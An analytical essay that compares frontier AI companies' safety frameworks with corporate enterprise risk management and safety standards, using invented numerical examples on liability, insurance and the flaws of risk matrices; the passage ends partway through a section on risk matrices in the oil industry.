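# Whether frontier AI safety frameworks inherit the blind spots of corporate risk management

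## What corporate risk management and AI safety frameworks are

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish documents explaining how they will keep the severe risks of those models acceptable. These documents are generally called safety frameworks, though companies use their own names for them, such as responsible scaling policy or preparedness framework. Large companies in many industries also practise enterprise risk management (ERM), a company-wide process for finding, scoring and treating risks to the company's objectives. Some critics fear that AI developers have carried the habits of ERM into their safety frameworks, and so rank risks by the company's potential losses instead of by the harm to everyone else. Other critics say the frameworks borrow too little from established risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*,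 Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks against the risk management of industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found many of its elements missing or vague.

To illustrate the dispute, suppose an AI company lists its risks for the coming year. They include a lawsuit by writers over training data and a malicious user causing mass casualties with a pathogen the model helped make. Because money and staff time are limited, the company must decide which risk to prioritize.

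Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the lawsuit has a one-in-four chance of happening and would cost the company $400 million. The misuse has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, and it would kill 100,000 people and wipe out the company, which is worth $50 billion. We can rank the two risks by organisational exposure, which is the loss to the company itself, or by societal harm, which is the whole loss to people, institutions and the environment, whoever bears it. The lawsuit ranks first by organisational exposure, because multiplying probability by loss gives $100 million for the lawsuit and $50 million for the misuse. The misuse ranks first by societal harm, because it carries an expected harm of 100 deaths and the lawsuit kills nobody.

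### How enterprise risk management works

Two guides dominate corporate risk management. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), which practitioners call ISO 31000, comes from the International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a private body sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. Both guides are voluntary, and ISO does not allow ISO 31000 to be used for certification, so a company that says it follows ISO 31000 has no certificate to prove it.

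The process begins with objectives. Under COSO's scheme, management and the board choose a strategy, turn it into business objectives and set a "risk appetite" to match. Similarly, under ISO 31000, the organisation specifies how much risk of each type it may take "relative to objectives" and decides how it will measure likelihood and consequences. Organisations make these choices before looking at any risks, and the choices strongly influence which risks they treat as important. If an AI company's objectives for the year are a revenue target, a model launch and a clean record with regulators, the authors' lawsuit clearly bears on them.

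Next the company looks for risks. ISO describes the aim as finding anything that might help or hinder an organisation in achieving its objectives, whether or not it controls the source. Staff commonly record the results in a risk register, which lists each risk with its score, owner and planned response. COSO stresses that ERM requires more than listing risks.

The next step is scoring, which ISO calls risk analysis. The analyst considers how likely each event is, how large its consequences would be and how well existing controls work. ISO allows the analysis to use words, numbers or both. Many companies use a risk matrix, a grid that assigns each risk a priority based on its likelihood and severity categories, though this method has mathematical faults. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, that this can be a problem when the consequences are severe, and that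 combining techniques generally helps. The pathogen line in the example describes such an event.

The company compares the scores with its risk tolerance, the most risk it is prepared to accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to set this limit, both from a companion standard on assessment techniques. "Risk bearing capacity" is the amount of risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. The other principle requires a company to reduce safety risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". A firm that used only the first would assess whether it could survive an event, which is useful for managing its finances but reveals little about the harm to people outside the firm.

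Where a risk exceeds the tolerance, the company treats it. ISO (2018) lists seven options:

- avoid the risk by not starting, or not continuing, the activity;
- take or increase the risk to pursue an opportunity;
- remove its source;
- change the likelihood;
- change the consequences;
- share the risk, for example through contracts or insurance;
- retain it by informed decision.

The company weighs how much each option would help it meet its objectives against the cost and effort, carries out the one it prefers, and checks whether the residual risk (what remains after the safeguards) is acceptable. If not, it repeats these steps.

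Finally, the results go to top management and the board. Under ISO, top management is accountable for managing risk, and oversight bodies, typically the board, are accountable for overseeing it. Under COSO, the board reviews and challenges management's strategy and risk appetite, and approves executives' pay and incentives. Management also assembles a "portfolio view" of the total risk the company has taken on.

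### Two definitions of risk

ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, which is why a risk standard can also cover opportunities. ISO defines a consequence as an outcome of an event "affecting objectives". If this is taken literally, an event that kills strangers but leaves all of the company's objectives intact has no consequences. That would rarely happen, because mass deaths would bring lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers. But the company would then record the deaths in its risk register because of their effect on the company, and weight them in proportion to that effect.

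COSO ties risk even more closely to the business. According to a summary by Management And Accounting Web, its 2016 draft defines risk as the possibility that events will affect "the achievement of strategy and business objectives".

A different definition of risk has existed alongside this one for years. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, advises people who write safety standards for products and systems. ISO issued it jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and risk as the probability of that harm combined with its severity. This definition does not refer to the manufacturer's objectives. The manufacturer's risk appetite does not determine which risks are tolerable either, because a tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context "based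 on the current values of society".

ISO/IEC's *Risk management vocabulary guidelines for use in standards* (2002) covered risk management in general and treated safety as a separate concept, referring readers to Guide 51 for it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues make a similar division for frontier AI. They take the sequence of steps from ISO 31000 and give priority to Guide 51 for the content, since protecting human life is the main aim.

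ISO's definition of risk does not specify whose objectives count, so it gives its harshest critics less support than they might like. An introductory sentence in the 2009 edition referred to the effect of uncertainty on "an organization's objectives", but a marked-up comparison of the two editions of ISO's *Risk management* (2018) shows that sentence struck out. Under the current text, companies should also consider their obligations and the views of stakeholders, including anyone a decision can affect, and justify their treatment of risks on more than economic grounds. COSO asks boards to check strategy against the company's mission and core values. An AI company could therefore include "nobody dies through misuse of our models" among its objectives and apply the whole ERM process to it.

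The guidance in ISO 31000 currently permits a company to keep a register of harms to the public but does not require one. It covers the risks that organisations face, and its purpose is "the creation and protection of value", so a company that registers only threats to its own revenue can follow every step. A third edition is on its way, and the comment period on a committee draft of ISO's *Risk management* closed in March 2026. The responsible ISO committee also has a working group on "societal risk management".

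Guide 51 also has a gap. Its definition of harm covers health, property and the environment but not institutions, which makes it narrower than societal harm. Under this definition, a model that helped someone rig an election would do no harm if nobody was injured and nothing was damaged.

The two definitions differ most clearly over what counts as successful treatment. If the company in the pathogen example buys insurance that would pay nine-tenths of its $50 billion loss, its expected loss from the misuse falls from $50 million to $5 million, before the premium. In a register that scores organisational exposure, the insurance is a successful treatment and the risk ranks lower, but the expected number of deaths is still 100. A contract that makes customers liable for misuse would have the same effect. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues do not count such measures as mitigation, because neither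 transferring nor accepting a risk reduces harm by itself.

Transferring a risk can make people safer if it leads to safeguards. An insurer may require safeguards before it writes the policy, or a contract may assign the duty of care to the party best placed to prevent the harm. But a register that records only the company's remaining loss does not show whether a policy has such conditions. This problem does not arise under Guide 51. Its procedure is to identify the users and others whom the product affects, consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, estimate the risk from each hazard, and reduce it until it is tolerable. Its measures do not include paying someone else to bear the loss.

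### What a safety framework is and how a threshold works

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of AI safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In May 2024 sixteen companies signed up to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. Each signatory agreed to publish a framework setting out the threshold at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below that threshold.

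METR counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Frameworks had also begun to appear in regulation by then, and Stelling and colleagues describe two examples. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act requires companies that sign it to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and a developer that violates its own can be fined up to $1 million.

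Most frameworks rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger set safeguards and serve as a proxy for levels of risk. For example, METR quotes OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons from the second version of the company's framework. OpenAI first works out how a model could contribute to severe harm in this field, then uses that to decide which ability to test for. Here, the ability is giving a novice (anyone with basic relevant training) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. If a model can do this, OpenAI calls the capability "High" and does not deploy the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. A further level, "Critical", covers abilities such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and requires safeguards even during development.

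The model's help has to be meaningful compared with the tools available in 2021. This standard measures marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline, so a company can change the result by changing the baseline.

Unlike a line in a risk register, the threshold does not rank risks such as the lawsuit and the pathogen. A model that crosses it needs safeguards whatever the authors' lawsuit might cost, and the test does not include the company's potential losses. But the threshold also does not specify a probability or a number of deaths. US aviation, by contrast, has a standard that states risk directly: failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues object that capability thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and neglect outside factors that affect how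 likely it is, such as who is trying to misuse the model.

These frameworks may not descend from ERM at all. They cover roughly the same stages (identification, analysis, treatment, governance), but so would almost any orderly way of handling danger, so the resemblance is weak evidence of inheritance. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) points out that Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. The paper also compares five companies' frameworks with the international standards and finds that the frameworks tend to leave their definition of risk implicit, so we cannot settle the question by looking up which definition the companies adopted.

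### Four questions

Whether the frameworks inherit the blind spots of ERM is several separate questions, because they could inherit some and not others. For example, a company might count the deaths of people outside it in full but decide for itself how many are acceptable. Or a regulator might set the acceptable level of risk, while the risk register lists only the company's own losses.

The critics' main charge is about whose losses the company counts, and the difference between ISO 31000 and Guide 51 shows this most clearly. A framework's stated purpose is relevant evidence. So is what happens when protecting the public would cost the company money, because people applying a document that names the public's losses can still weigh their own.

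**How does the company score losses?** Counting the right losses helps little if the scale gives very different losses the same score. For example, a matrix whose top severity category begins at ten deaths puts ten deaths and 100,000 deaths in the same category. Capability thresholds avoid this fault, but Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues could not tell whether the tiers for different dangers correspond to equal levels of risk.

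A risk has to be identified before anyone can score it. Enterprise risk management (ERM) looks for threats to a company's objectives, so it can miss harms that never affect the company. Most AI safety frameworks instead start from a preset list of risks. METR found that the most common entries are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, while only some lists include large-scale persuasion. Risk management standards are arguably the better model for identifying risks, since they set out a process for discovering them, while the frameworks mostly list what such a process is presumed to find.

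In ERM, the organisation decides what risk is acceptable, through its management and board. Guide 51 bases this on the values of society but doesn't name anyone to represent them. In some dangerous industries, public authorities set a numerical limit. In British nuclear power, for example, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. The signatories at Seoul committed to setting their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors including home governments as appropriate". In this respect, the AI frameworks are much closer to ERM than to nuclear safety, even where the harm would fall entirely on people outside the company.

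## Why a company and the public would rank the same risks differently

In the example of the lawsuit and the pathogen, the two rankings disagreed because the company would bear the whole cost of the lawsuit but only a small part of the cost of the deaths. A short formula shows when this happens. Suppose that an event has probability *p* and does harm worth *L* dollars to people outside the company. The company bears a share *s* of that harm, through damages, fines and lost business, and it cannot lose more than its total worth, *A*. Its organisational exposure is then

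*p* × min(*sL*, *A*),

where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. The expected societal harm is *pL*.

Dividing the exposure by the harm gives min(*s*, *A*/*L*), the fraction of each dollar of harm that the company pays. If this fraction were one-tenth for every risk, the company would have too little reason to spend on safety, but it would still rank its risks as the public does. The rankings can differ only if the fraction varies between risks.

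### Three risks, two rankings

A hypothetical AI company worth $500 billion, much larger than the earlier one, faces three risks in the coming year (all the numbers are invented). The first is a copyright suit with a 20% chance of costing it $10 billion, which it would pay in full. The second is a catastrophe with a 0.1% chance of happening, which would do $10 trillion of harm, equivalent to a million deaths if each is counted as $10 million. The third is certain to happen: the company's models make scams more convincing, and ten million people lose $500 each, for a total of $5 billion. Few victims can trace their loss to a particular model, so the company pays only 1% of that total.

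| Risk | Probability | Harm to others | Company's exposure | Expected societal harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright suit | 20% | $10bn | $2bn | at most $2bn |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% | $10tn | $0.5bn | $10bn |
| Scams | 100% | $5bn | $0.05bn | $5bn |

Ranking the risks by exposure puts the suit first, the catastrophe second and the scams last, while ranking them by societal harm puts the catastrophe first, the scams second and the suit last. The suit's societal harm is "at most" $2 billion because damages only move money from the company to the authors. Society loses whatever the infringement cost the authors, which may be less than the award.

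This result depends on the probabilities. If the catastrophe had a 0.4% chance of happening, the company's exposure to it would equal its exposure to the suit. For the public, the catastrophe overtakes the suit at 0.02%. The two rankings therefore disagree about this pair only between 0.02% and 0.4%. An executive who thought the catastrophe was more likely than 0.4% would rank it above the suit out of self-interest alone. A higher probability estimate can't move the scams up in the same way, because they are already certain.

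### Companies that cannot pay

The cap *A* reflects limited liability, under which shareholders can lose no more than they invested in a company. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how such a cap affects safety. A party is "judgment proof" if it cannot pay the full amount for which a court finds it liable. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000. As a result, people take up dangerous activities too often and take too little care when doing them. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and then invest too little in the plant's safety.

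In the model, an injurer spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*). Society does best when the cost of care plus the expected harm, *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, is smallest. At that point, one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. But a risk-neutral company with only *A* to lose minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*A*, so it stops when one more dollar of care would reduce its own expected loss by one dollar. For the company facing the $10 trillion catastrophe, that dollar would still prevent $20 of expected harm. An injurer with few enough assets takes no care at all.

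Those results hold under strict liability, where injurers pay for whatever harm they cause. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they took less than due care. This gives a company a stronger incentive to be careful, because it avoids liability completely if it meets the standard. Shavell shows that a company will meet the standard even if its assets are somewhat less than the harm it could cause. If its assets are far less, it will take too little care under this rule too. Courts would also have to decide what due care means for a company that trains frontier models.

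Shavell's model fixes the size of the harm, but if the size can vary, the company also loses its financial reason to make a catastrophe less severe. Suppose a better emergency response would reduce the harm from $10 trillion to $1 trillion. The expected societal harm falls by $9 billion, but if the company is liable for most of the harm, its exposure remains $0.5 billion because it goes bankrupt either way. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes a similar point in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* about an AI system that kills one million people. Once the damages exceed the company's assets and insurance, further harm doesn't affect its finances.

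Small companies reach this point much sooner. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes start-ups that sell automated legal help to thousands of users and could not pay even a fraction of the damages if their systems made systematic errors. Many of them limit their liability in their terms of service, which also lowers *s*.

A company may avoid paying because nobody can prove that it caused the harm, or because it has run out of money. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish these cases, which affect incentives identically in the simplest models of tort law but not in more realistic ones. They also need different remedies. Better methods for tracing scams to the AI models used to write them would raise *s* but would not make a company more able to pay.

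### Blame and the defensible process

The formula treats a company as a single decision-maker with one balance sheet. But managers also have their own jobs and reputations to protect, and some sociologists of risk think this changes which dangers an organisation attends to.

*A theory of risk colonization* (Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell, 2006) distinguishes societal risks, which threaten members of society and their environment, from institutional risks, which threaten regulatory organisations and the legitimacy of their rules and methods. No regulator can prevent every failure, and when outsiders demand more transparency and accountability, they expose these failures. The regulator then has to manage the threat to itself. It can do this by describing its work in terms of risk, because stating a probability of failure acknowledges in advance that things may go wrong. In an article published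 by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2006), Rothstein mentions local authorities that took down hanging baskets although there had been no accidents. He warns that regulators may put managing their own risks ahead of managing the public's.

Critics of AI companies can use this argument only with care, because it concerns public bodies whose job is to protect others. It also allows that fear of blame can make a regulator's decisions more robust, in which case managing the risk to the institution also reduces the risk to society.

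In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), the accounting professor Michael Power applies a similar idea to companies and professions. He begins with auditors, whose primary risk is that a client's accounts are materially wrong and whose secondary risk is that they lose money or reputation over it themselves. He argues that organisations of many kinds have shifted their effort towards secondary risk. As internal controls multiply, staff worry about visibly failing to comply with them and produce documents that an auditor can follow. Under new money-laundering rules, for example, British accountants were expected to flood the authorities with "defensive" reports, which protect the accountant who files them whether or not they help catch a criminal.

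An AI company's evaluation records could likewise protect managers from blame. If a model causes a disaster, a manager who followed every step of the safety framework can cite the records in their defence, even if the steps were the wrong ones. The same records could also help the company find a dangerous capability before release, so we can't tell which purpose they serve just from the fact that they exist.

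Reputation can also make a company overreact. Power recalls that in 1995 Shell planned to dispose of Brent Spar, an old oil installation, at sea. Calculations showed that this would do the least environmental harm, but campaigners objected, drivers boycotted Shell's petrol stations and the company lost money. In the formula's terms, *s* can be greater than one. A company may lose far more than anyone else from a harmless but embarrassing event, and so have reason to rank it above a real danger the public has not noticed.

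Power calls his initial survey of accountancy magazines impressionistic, and his argument rests on examples, so it offers a plausible mechanism but doesn't measure its strength. He also concedes that the two risks can coincide in organisations whose main assets are intangible. *Reputational risk as a logic of organizing in late modernity* (Power, Scheytt and colleagues, 2009) later described reputation as a pervasive influence on what organisations attend to. That influence may sometimes help the public. In Risk&Regulation (2009), a magazine on risk research, Philipp Pattberg found that corporations felt more responsible for climate change when people framed it as a business risk, though he questioned how effective this was against climate change itself.

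### Who should set the limit

Companies that compare their risks with a limit also have to decide where to set it. Norway's petroleum regulations require each operator to set its own acceptance criteria for major accidents and environmental damage, on the principle that the operator is fully responsible for controlling its hazards. Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, examined this practice using expected utility theory, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. They concluded that criteria set by industry would not in general serve society, and that if such criteria are used at all, the authorities should set them, as they do in the UK.

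Suppose a safeguard would halve the probability of the catastrophe in the table, from 0.1% to 0.05%, at a cost of $1 billion. It would reduce expected societal harm by $5 billion, so society should want it. But it would reduce the company's own expected losses by only $0.25 billion. A company that could choose its own risk limit and counted only its own losses would therefore set the limit at 0.1% or higher, which it could meet without the safeguard.

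One of the two, Terje Aven, had earlier questioned whether anyone should set such limits in advance. Aven and Vinnem (2004) proposed judging safety measures by their cost-effectiveness, in a broad sense, without any preset criteria. This avoids having a company stop once it reaches its limit, even though the next safeguard would be cheap. But someone still has to decide whose losses count, and a company that counted only its own would reject the $1 billion safeguard under this method too. *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria*, from Norway's petroleum safety regulator, Havtil, compares four regulatory approaches, all of which had advantages and disadvantages.

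*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define how much AI risk is acceptable. It notes that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that whatever risk they estimated is acceptable. Setting a limit in advance would prevent this, but it would also increase the incentive to produce a low estimate. If a regulator sets the limit and the company still makes the estimate, the company's bias may therefore just affect the estimate instead. Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, the paper recommends that companies use risk limits for now to help choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those thresholds.

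Rothstein's theory suggests that regulators could also be influenced by concern for their own reputations. A regulator that expected more blame for a visible accident than for a diffuse harm could set stricter limits on the risk of accidents. The case for letting authorities decide is that they answer to the people who bear the harm, which makes them better placed than a company but doesn't guarantee a good choice.

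### What could bring the rankings together

A company may also care about losses to others, and the law can change how much the company itself loses. The argument so far leaves out both possibilities.

The law could make AI companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability should be central because it acts directly on the main policy problem of frontier AI. Liability would work well for the scams. If the company had to pay for all the losses they cause, its exposure would rise from $0.05 billion to $5 billion, and the scams would move from last place to first. But its exposure to the catastrophe would stay at $0.5 billion, because bankruptcy already caps it, so even under full liability for everything the catastrophe would rank last, behind the scams and the suit.

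Compulsory insurance could help with the cap. An insurer that had to pay for the catastrophe would charge a premium based on its expected cost, so the company would pay for the harm in advance. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a version modelled on nuclear power, in which developers would be strictly liable up to a limit well above what they could pay themselves and would have to carry insurance. Voluntary insurance is unlikely to be enough. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses he would never have had to pay.

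Whether insurance also makes companies more careful depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer can easily check that a utility has installed a safety device, but may not know how well the utility trains its operators. If the premium does not reflect precautions like training, a fully insured company has less reason to take them than one that stands to lose all its assets. An insurer of AI companies would face the same problem with any safeguard that depends on how staff behave.

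Insurance would also do little to close the gap between the company's expected cost and the expected harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether frontier AI companies could pay about $20 billion in damages, most or all of which insurers could feasibly cover. The company in the example could pay that from its own assets. Adding a $20 billion policy to its $500 billion in assets would raise its expected cost from the catastrophe only from $0.5 billion to $0.52 billion, when the expected harm is $10 billion.

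In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that most of the expected harm lies in disasters for which compensation would not be feasible. He proposes punitive damages that would charge companies for this harm before such a disaster happens. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he explains that courts would impose them in "near miss" cases, where a company causes a harm that is associated with the larger risk but small enough for it to pay for. This could close the gap if near misses were common. In the example, a 20% yearly chance of a near miss would let courts recover the full $10 billion of expected harm by charging $50 billion each time. With a 2% chance, they would have to charge $500 billion, the company's entire worth. Weil acknowledges that some risks may produce no near misses. In a talk at Harvard College (2026), he combined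 punitive damages with strict liability and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

Shavell also considers remedies that do not rely on the company's money. Regulators can require precautions if they know which ones to require. But a company that complies still doesn't pay for the expected harm that remains, so it may take on too much risky activity. Criminal penalties give executives something to lose besides the company's assets. Regulators can also restrict the activity to companies with a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) finds that this makes people less likely to engage in a dangerous activity when they shouldn't, but also has disadvantages. For the catastrophe in the table, the minimum would be $10 trillion, which would exclude every company.

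Reputational damage can cost a company money even for harms that the law ignores. If customers left after learning about the scams, *s* would rise. But customers are least likely to learn about the diffuse harms that the company already undercounts. A ruined reputation also cannot cost shareholders more than the whole value of the company.

Founders and staff who care about the outcome are different because their concern has no cap. Suppose the company's leaders count each dollar of harm to others as some fraction of a dollar lost by the company, and add this to its exposure. The catastrophe then outranks the suit at 19 cents or more, but the scams outrank the suit only at 65 cents. Moderate concern for other people is enough to correct the ranking of the largest harms, but not of the diffuse ones. A public-benefit charter, which writes a social purpose into the company's constitution, can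 give directors legal room to act on such concern, but it does not determine how much weight they give it when safety is expensive.

The company's exposure to a 0.1% risk of extinction is $0.5 billion, the same as its exposure to a 0.1% risk of ordinary bankruptcy, even though extinction would destroy everyone else along with the company. The people who run the company would also lose their own lives and families, which gives them a powerful reason for caution, though still only a tiny part of humanity's reason. Their reason is weaker if they expect a rival to build the same system anyway. In his post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil warns that one lab's advances could push others to move faster and less carefully, and that the first lab could not properly be held liable for the resulting harm.

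The formula cannot show how much weight the leaders of a real AI company give to other people's losses, which is a question of fact. Koessler and colleagues observe that many frontier companies seem to consider harms and benefits to society when they make major decisions, but without clear limits on the risk they will accept. The theory suggests looking at how a company spends its money. A company that counted only its own losses would spend generously on preventing lawsuits and embarrassment, but nothing on making a catastrophe less deadly if it expected to go bankrupt anyway.

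## What mathematics and experiments show about risk matrices

Even if a company counted everyone's losses, the risk matrix, a common tool for scoring them, could still rank risks in the wrong order. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) explains the mathematical reasons. Other researchers have since looked for the same faults in matrices used in oil drilling and blood transfusion, and have tested how well people read matrices.

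### Building and reading a matrix

*Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, an article in the Society of Petroleum Engineers' JPT, describes how companies usually make and use a risk matrix. The company chooses the size of the grid, most often five by five, and colours the cells. Green usually means that a risk is acceptable, yellow that staff should monitor it and reduce it if possible, and red that they must mitigate it. Staff then list events, estimate the probability and consequences of each, place each in a cell and rank them by score.

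The matrix below is an invented example of a common design. An amount on a boundary belongs to the higher category. Each score is the likelihood number multiplied by the severity number. Scores up to 4 are green, 5 to 12 are yellow, and 15 or more are red.

| Likelihood in a year | Severity 1: under $1m | 2: $1m–$20m | 3: $20m–$200m | 4: $200m–$1bn | 5: $1bn or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: 60% or more | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
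| 4: 30–60% | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 3: 10–30% | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 2: 1–10% | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 1: under 1% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The catastrophe from the earlier example, with a 0.1% chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, falls in the bottom right cell and scores 5. An event with a 0.9% chance of doing $1 billion of harm falls in the same cell. Its expected harm is $9 million, while the catastrophe's is $10 billion, about 1,100 times as much. Cox calls this fault "range compression".

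An event with a 40% chance of doing $100 million of harm has an expected harm of only $40 million, but it scores 4 × 3 = 12, more than twice the catastrophe's score. Even if the catastrophe did a thousand times more damage, it would still score 5, the highest score possible in the bottom row.

The multiplication is also questionable in itself. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) explains that the category numbers only give an order, like finishing places in a race, and that multiplying them has no defined meaning. Wolters Kluwer's *What's in a number?* (2018) uses an example matrix from the UK's civil aviation regulator in which a nuisance that is likely to occur many times scores 10, while an event that may occur and seriously injure people scores 9.

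### Cox's results

Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. A matrix does not rank events within the same cell, and the ranges of expected harm in different cells may overlap. In the matrix above, an event that scores 9 can have an expected harm of nearly $60 million, while one that scores 12 can have only $6 million. The 10% figure does not show how often a matrix would fail to rank a given company's risks correctly, because those risks are not random pairs.

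A matrix can also give the higher rating to the smaller risk. Krisper retells an example based on an American military standard, in which one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top frequency rating, but the ounce counts as negligible and the ten pounds as marginal or critical, so the small leak rates medium and the large one high. Yet the small leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, compared with ten for the large one. A company could misrate the AI-written scams in the earlier example in the same way. The severity is in the lowest category if the company scores each $500 theft as a separate event, but in the highest if it scores the year's total of $5 billion.

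Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when frequent events are mild and rare events are severe. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, by Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), explains the argument with a two-by-two matrix. Frequency and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, with the border between "low" and "high" at 0.5. An event that is low on both is a low risk, and one that is high on only one is a medium risk. Suppose the two scores always add up to 0.75, so that more severe events are rarer.

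An event with a frequency and severity of 0.375 each is a low risk on this matrix, and its expected harm is 0.375 × 0.375, or about 0.14. An event with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 is a medium risk, but its expected harm is only 0.065. The matrix misorders every pair of low and medium risks whose frequency and severity add up to 0.75, as they do for both of these events. When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product grows as they get closer together, and the matrix gives the low rating to the events whose numbers are closest. All the low risks therefore have an expected harm above 0.125, and all the medium risks have one below it. Tossing a coin would do better than using the matrix, since it would put half of these pairs in the right order.

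That example is deliberately extreme, but Cox thought the pattern behind it might be common in practice, because many organisations face a mix of rare disasters and frequent small losses. Vatanpour and colleagues add that risk management itself helps create the pattern by making the most serious hazards rarer.

The researchers looked for cases where the matrix rated a smaller risk above a larger one, using Canadian data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, and the risks in the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000. But the matrix, which used logarithmic categories, did not rate any of the real infections above a riskier one. The error appeared only when the researchers added four artificial infections generated from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these rated medium although their estimated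 risk was far below that of a virus that rated low. The error can therefore occur with realistic numbers, but the researchers found its practical scope limited.

Cox's third result is that a company cannot allocate resources well using the categories alone. The score does not reflect what a safeguard costs and may not reflect what it achieves. The $1 billion safeguard from the earlier example would halve the probability of the catastrophe, but the score would stay at 5. Another safeguard that reduced the probability of a $100 million event from 31% to 29% would reduce expected harm by only $2 million, but it would lower the score from 12 to 9. *Risk matrices* (Pickering and Cowley, 2010) notes that people use matrices to justify spending and to demonstrate that a control has worked. A manager whose bonus depended on the scores would choose the second safeguard.

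Finally, Cox points out that the inputs are ambiguous, because nobody can objectively assign one severity category to an event with many possible outcomes. Suppose one kind of misuse usually does no damage but occasionally kills thousands of people, and another always does moderate damage. An analyst who scores the most likely outcome will rank the second kind as more severe, while one who scores the worst outcome will rank the first as more severe, and both can have filled in the matrix correctly.

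### Rules for a consistent matrix

Cox asked what a matrix would need in order to be at least roughly consistent with expected harm. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, goes through his three conditions:

- Every event in a red cell must have a higher expected harm than every event in a green cell. Cox calls this weak consistency.
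- If an event becomes steadily more likely and more severe, it must pass through an intermediate colour on its way from green to red.
- Events with equal expected harm should have the same colour. A grid cannot achieve this exactly, because lines of equal expected harm are curves and the borders of the cells are straight, so Cox applies it only to red and green.

Under these modest conditions, the whole left column and bottom row must be green, and the second column and second row cannot contain red. A three-colour, three-by-three matrix has only one valid colouring, with a single red cell in the top right corner. A four-by-four matrix also has only one, with four red cells in that corner.

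The invented matrix above passes the first test, because its least harmful red events have an expected harm of $12 million and its most harmful green ones have just under $10 million. Yet the catastrophe, at $10 billion, is yellow. Weak consistency requires only that red events have more expected harm than green ones, so it puts almost no limit on the harm of yellow events.

Recolouring the cell would not help, because its top severity category has no upper limit. A red cell would include a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion, an expected harm of $1,000, while a green cell would include the catastrophe. Cox's theorem avoids this problem because it uses a severity scale with a maximum, which limits the expected harm of even the worst event in the bottom row. A company that copied his colouring but left the top category open would colour any event green, including human extinction,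 if its probability were below 1%.

### Matrices in the oil industry

Oil companies use risk matrices heavily, and petroleum engineers have published many examples. In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014) searched a database of the industry's papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. They dropped those published before 2000, kept those that recommended matrices as best practice and showed one in use, and removed repeated examples. All 30 remaining papers broke at least one of Cox's conditions. In eight, an event in a yellow cell could have a higher expected loss than the events in the red cells.

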